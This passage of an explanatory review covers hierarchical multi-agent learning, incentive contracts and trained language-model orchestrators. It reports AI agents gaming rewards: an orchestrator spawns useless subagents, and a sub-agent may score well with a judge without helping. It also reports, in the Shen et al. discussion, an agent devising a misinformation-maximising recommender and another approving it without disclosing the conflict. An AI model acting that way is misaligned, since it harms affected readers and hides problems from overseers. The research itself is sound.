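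During training, the manager had access to the agents' learning. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the finished payment scheme. The total stayed about as high, and the new agents followed the manager's recommendations in 80 to 90 percent of situations. Paying out the same budget as a fixed share of the team's earnings worked much worse, because the payments were too large in some situations and too small in others. On a smaller grid, the manager had to use a form of nudging.

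The manager in this test could see every action, which removes half of the principal-agent problem. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) addresses the case where several workers' actions are hidden. The researchers knew of no earlier practical algorithm for that case.

### When the manager keeps too much

Keeping one side's behavior fixed can make learning easier. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), for example, the manager learned what share of the proceeds to offer a language model that had already finished training, and settled close to the theoretically optimal share.

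In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) let a manager and two workers learn together from scratch. The workers differ in skill, and the manager can see what each one produces but not how skilled it is. The manager offers both workers the same share of their output and keeps the rest. A worker can refuse the contract, and acting under it costs the worker a fixed amount.

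The manager can ruin this arrangement by learning too fast. Before the workers learn to refuse bad offers, a share of zero looks best to it, and once they do learn, nobody works. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore made the manager learn much more slowly than the workers. They also tried penalising it for inequality between all three parties. The table shows the total earnings of the manager and workers, averaged over five runs, in a version of the Coin Game and in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents collect resources, trade them and build houses:

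| Manager | Coin Game | Gather-Trade-Build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 171.0 |
| Learns to maximise its own earnings | 3.4 | 134.5 |
| Always offers two thirds | 45.5 | 180.7 |
| Learns, with a penalty for inequality (three settings) | 44.6 to 45.5 | 152.3 to 306.4 |

A manager rewarded only for its own earnings left both teams worse off than they were without a manager, and in the Coin Game it nearly stopped production. Its slower learning did not prevent this. Tłuczek and colleagues explain that when an offer barely covers a worker's costs, the worker has no reason to explore and improve.

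The case for learned contracts is weaker. In the Coin Game, the best learned contract produced a total no higher than a fixed share of two thirds did, although the poorest party did better (14.7 against 11.2). In Gather-Trade-Build, the large gain came from one of three settings and varied a lot between runs. The other two settings did worse than the fixed share.

M3RL's manager also gave its workers bonuses out of its own reward, but those workers were scripted and could not become discouraged. When workers learn, the manager has to consider what they learn from its offers as well as how much reward it gives up.

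### Finding out what learners want

A manager that knew its workers' preferences could set such offers more precisely. It might try to learn them by raising the bonus for iron until a worker switches from gold, but the result can be misleading when the worker is also learning, because past payments still influence its current choices.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give a method that works despite this. The manager sees how often each worker chooses each action and can pay for any of them, but at first it knows nothing about what the workers want. It keeps lowering its payments for whatever the worker favours until all the actions are about equally attractive. The manager can then infer the worker's preferences from the average payments. If iron needs a payment 1 higher than gold to be equally attractive, the worker values gold 1 more than iron.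 With several workers, the manager also sends signals that let it study them separately.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the manager can learn the workers' preferences to any accuracy, and can then steer the workers towards the best outcome for itself, after accounting for what it pays. The proof covers any workers whose learning leaves them, in the long run, no worse off on average than if they had always taken their best single action. It applies to one game repeated many times, not to a world that changes as the workers act.

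The number of rounds grows as a power of the number of joint actions, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Ten workers with four possible goals each have about a million joint actions, so the guarantee may not be of much practical use for large teams. The condition on the workers' learning also rules out a worker that keeps giving up reward to hide what it wants. Tłuczek and colleagues leave workers that deceive the manager to future research.

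## What these systems suggest about AI managers running teams

An FMH worker starts out knowing nothing and learns its job under its manager. A worker built from a language model can already read, write code and search the web, and it brings habits from its earlier training. In many teams it receives no reward for doing its job. Feudal hierarchies are therefore only a rough guide to teams of these workers, and researchers have so far run few experiments on such teams.

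### Orders in plain text

Engineers call a language model an orchestrator when it splits a task and hands the parts to other language-model agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a team whose orchestrator creates workers during the task, runs several of them at once and combines their reports. The orchestrator also writes each worker a role and a prompt describing one part of the task, and chooses the worker's model and tools.

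As in FMH, one manager directs several workers that act at the same time, but the orders work differently. An FMH manager picks an order from a list that the designer wrote, and its choice sets the worker's reward. An orchestrator writes a sentence, such as "find every supplier whose contract ends this year", and the worker complies because it was previously trained to follow instructions. The worker can also write back, which FMH workers could not do.

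The manager and workers are often the same model given different prompts. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), for example, a supervisor directs sub-agents built on the same base model, and training changes only the supervisor.

It is often unclear whether a company has trained its orchestrator to manage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, found that the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator was Moonshot's Kimi model. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, run agents in parallel, but had not disclosed whether they train the agents to coordinate.

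### Training the manager and freezing the workers

*Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot, 2026) describes a method that updates only the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Its workers, called subagents, are saved versions of the model from partway through training, and their weights stay fixed. The final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did, so Moonshot treats their reports as part of the orchestrator's environment. Ahilan and Dayan did the reverse, holding the manager fixed while the workers practised. Language-model workers can skip that practice because they are already competent.

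The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subagents that finish) + (quality of the final result)

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that never delegates can't learn how useful delegating is, just as an FMH manager can give up on a goal too early. But rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents encourages it to create many of them without dividing the work sensibly. The second part discourages this by rewarding only subtasks that subagents complete. An orchestrator could presumably still earn this reward by handing out trivial subtasks, which may be one reason Moonshot shrinks λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the final result counts by the end.

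Moonshot also limits the time a team may take, measured in critical steps. For each stage of the task, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, while a single agent would need 52 steps to do the three jobs in turn. Splitting the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 would shorten the stage to 16 critical steps, but splitting the 10-step job would leave it at 31.

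The swarm scored 79.0 percent on searches that call for a long list of items, against 72.8 percent for a single agent. The measure penalises both missing and wrong items. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times faster. In its launch announcement, Kimi claimed that a swarm of up to 100 subagents cut running time by 80 percent in internal evaluations. These are the company's own figures. They compare a swarm with a single agent, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training the orchestrator and how much from having more workers.

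Other managers are also trained on more than the task reward. The reward in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds up scores for a correct answer, a valid format, and efficiency, plus a bonus for running things in parallel and trying different tools. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) trains its main agent on feedback about both the subgoals and the whole task. The clinical supervisor is rewarded for calling the right sub-agents as well as for the right outcome, which improved its choices and the accuracy of its answers.

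### Training both levels

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a manager and a worker together, each with its own weights. The manager plans how to answer a question and sends subtasks to the worker, which searches and reads web pages. Their method, M-GRPO, runs the pair eight times on each question and makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

The main agent's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer. The sub-agent's reward is 0.1 for format, 0.4 if the main agent's final answer is correct, and up to 0.5 from a language model that judges how well it did its subtask. A sub-agent that does perfect work receives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 if the main agent reaches the wrong answer, while one that does worthless work receives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 if the main agent gets the answer right anyway.

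Hong and colleagues call the balance between rewarding the final answer and rewarding the subtask crucial. With too much weight on the final answer, a good sub-agent loses reward for other agents' mistakes, and with too much on the subtask, it learns to score well with the judge in ways that don't help the team. Wolpert and Tumer's two conditions, learnability and alignment, guard against these failures. The published comparisons don't vary the weights, though, so the choice rests on the researchers' judgement.

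Training both agents gave better results than training only the main agent on all three test sets of web research questions. A single agent with the sub-agent's tools earned the lowest rewards during training. Hong and colleagues averaged three test runs of each trained system, which reduces the effect of chance in answering but not in training. The two-agent system used twice as many processors as the single agent. The experiments had only one worker model, which the main agent could call repeatedly, so they provide little evidence about workers that interfere with each other.

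| System | Manager's reward | Workers' reward |
|---|---|---|
| FMH | Task reward | Subgoal reward, plus own collision penalty in one task |
| Kimi K2.5 | Final result, plus temporary rewards for creating subagents and for subtasks finished | None, weights fixed |
| Clinical supervisor | Right sub-agents called and right outcome | None, weights fixed |
| M-GRPO | Correct answer and format | Subtask quality, the team's answer and format |

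Strict reward hiding seems to be rare in language-model teams. Of the 84 works Zhang collected, 15 mix several kinds of reward, 10 give all agents a shared one, and only 4 rely on individual rewards. Zhang chose the works by hand and warns against treating the counts as typical of the whole field.

### Language models as managers

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) studies a manager that runs a mixed team of people and AI agents for a client. It models their work as a game in which every agent sees only part of the situation. The manager is rewarded according to the client's goals and penalized for breaking constraints. A worker's reward may depend only on finishing its own tasks well and on time. Masters and colleagues point out that such a worker might put those tasks ahead of the whole project.

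They tested managers based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a simulator with 20 projects, such as an airline launch and a university accreditation, and ran each one five times. One manager chose the type of its next action at random. Another reasoned step by step about what to do next. The third assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1:

| Manager | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
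|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons at every step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that stepped back achieved more of the client's goals, and in 16 of the 20 projects it was much faster than the one that kept intervening. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. The manager that reasoned at every step respected more constraints, especially in projects with many documents and audits. It completed 80 percent of the tasks it created but achieved less than a third of the goals, so the language-model team also finished many subtasks without achieving most of its goals.

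Nobody trained these managers or their workers for the test, and the human workers were simulated. The model allows for self-interested workers, but the experiments didn't test this. Models stronger than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may manage better.

### Teams and single agents compared

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents built on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments use its Claude models. In ten tasks, a team of AI consultants writes a business proposal, and each task is based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In two more, a project manager splits a programming job into tickets for coding agents, which approve each other's work. One job is to build a program that recommends news articles from a collection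 in which false stories get more views. The other is to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. The two programs needed no judge, because the researchers could count the false articles and the missed sepsis cases. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. The table gives the difference between team and single agent, on scales from 0 to 1, for that model and the later Opus 4.5:

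| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical, but this explains only about 22 percent of the gap between teams and single agents in the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1. Human raters also scored 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, and their scores averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

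The gap between single agents and teams depends on the model. With Opus 4.5 it nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, the news task, Opus 4.5 was more cautious than the older model by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send properly formatted emails.

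The consulting teams are not feudal hierarchies, because the agents email one another freely and some of the organisations have no chain of command. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 such organisations and found that their structure made little difference. The programming team is closer to FMH, but it has no rewards and nobody trained it as a team.

### Where a wrong aim can enter

Under strict reward hiding, an error in the task reward reaches only the manager, while the workers keep following the manager's instructions. A designer worried about drift, a gradual change in what the team pursues, could then monitor just the manager.

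Kimi's training fits this argument. The reward for creating subagents encouraged the orchestrator to create useless ones, and the subagents didn't contribute to the problem because their weights never changed. Freezing the workers also makes them predictable. Moonshot reports more stable learning as a result, although M-GRPO's better scores suggest that a team may lose some performance when its workers can't learn. Predictable workers can still be unsafe, because they will carry out bad orders as reliably as good ones.

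The argument covers only what a team learns from its reward. M-GRPO's sub-agent is also rewarded partly for the final answer, so an error in grading that answer would affect both levels. A worker can also introduce a wrong aim even when no training takes place. In one run of the news task, the coding agent that wrote the evaluation script devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible. It asked the agent in charge of ranking for approval. That agent had built a more balanced method itself, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Someone watching only the manager would have missed this exchange.

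### Orders that leave something out

An FMH worker has no way to tell that an order is wrong, but a language model knows a great deal about what people want and can recognise a harmful request. Shen and colleagues asked a single Opus 4.1 agent to help a bank earn more from lower-income borrowers who refinance often and pay late fees. The agent refused and proposed fairer loans, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value.

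A team of agents running the same model planned to market to areas with household incomes below $45,000 and encourage borrowers to refinance. The plan scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value. Some agents had raised concerns, and the team responded by adding paperwork to the plan to defend the bank against regulators.

A worker can judge an order only by what it is told, so an agent asked to search the web for market data or calculate revenue per customer sees nothing objectionable. Across the consulting tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks did not. Single agents, which always saw the whole request, considered ethics every time. In the news task, too, single agents usually built in fixed safeguards against false stories, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams hardly ever did.

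Objections also need to reach someone who will act on them. When some agents raised concerns, colleagues busy with their own tasks ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those who had gone along. Other agents noticed a problem but added a warning to the plan instead of rejecting it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the agents' training to be helpful.

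An obvious remedy is to include the purpose and the constraints in every order. This gives up some of the information hiding that Dayan and Hinton wanted, but a few extra sentences take a language model little computation to process. Shen and colleagues didn't report testing this remedy, but they found that simple review steps failed to close the gap.

### Costs that fall on the rest of the team

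When workers are rewarded for their own subgoals, the manager has to deal with the effects they have on each other, as in the corridor. There is little evidence yet that language-model workers learn to behave like the two drivers there. Frozen workers can't learn to, and M-GRPO has only one worker, so there is no other worker for it to hinder.

Workers can still cause problems for one another even when nothing rewards them for it. The reviewers in the programming team tended to run existing tests and approve a ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes someone else is responsible for catching problems. Rewarding each reviewer for faults found might help, but it could also encourage them to invent faults.

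Some of the consultants also had instructions to ignore ethics. The best available trade-off between business value and ethics came only from teams whose members all had the same kind of instructions. Including a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a matching gain for the business. So a manager that combines agents with conflicting aims may get the drawbacks of both kinds.

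The manager's own reward can leave out costs too. Critical steps count only the slowest subagent, so a hundred subagents that each take 30 steps count the same as one. If the operator pays for every step, this measure leaves out most of what the subagents cost. A designer who cares about that cost has to add it to the manager's reward.

### What a manager can ask for, and what anyone can check

FMH's list of landmarks didn't include an order like "drive carefully", but an orchestrator can write one. Giving goals as sentences removes most of the limit on what a manager can ask for, though the manager may still leave out instructions that the work needs. On the same projects, GPT-5 broke tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and used 26 times as many links between tasks. It achieved more goals, but it still neglected the client and broke constraints.

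Written goals allow this freedom, but they are much harder to score. A program can measure the distance to a landmark exactly, whereas Hong and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether a sub-agent had researched a question well. That model's mistakes then become part of the sub-agent's reward. Written orders are also harder to inspect. A designer can check every order on a fixed list in advance, but can read written orders only as they appear, and there are many to read when a manager directs a swarm of 100 subagents.

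Small simulations with fixed goal lists may also be a poor guide because much of FMH's lead probably came from its ready-made vocabulary. Language models already share a language, so FMH's scores with ten listeners are little evidence of how ten language models would do. The argument about missing information is more likely to apply to language models, since a worker can't respect a constraint it has never seen, whatever its training. But the size of the effect varies with the model and the task, and the feudal argument doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged in the news task.
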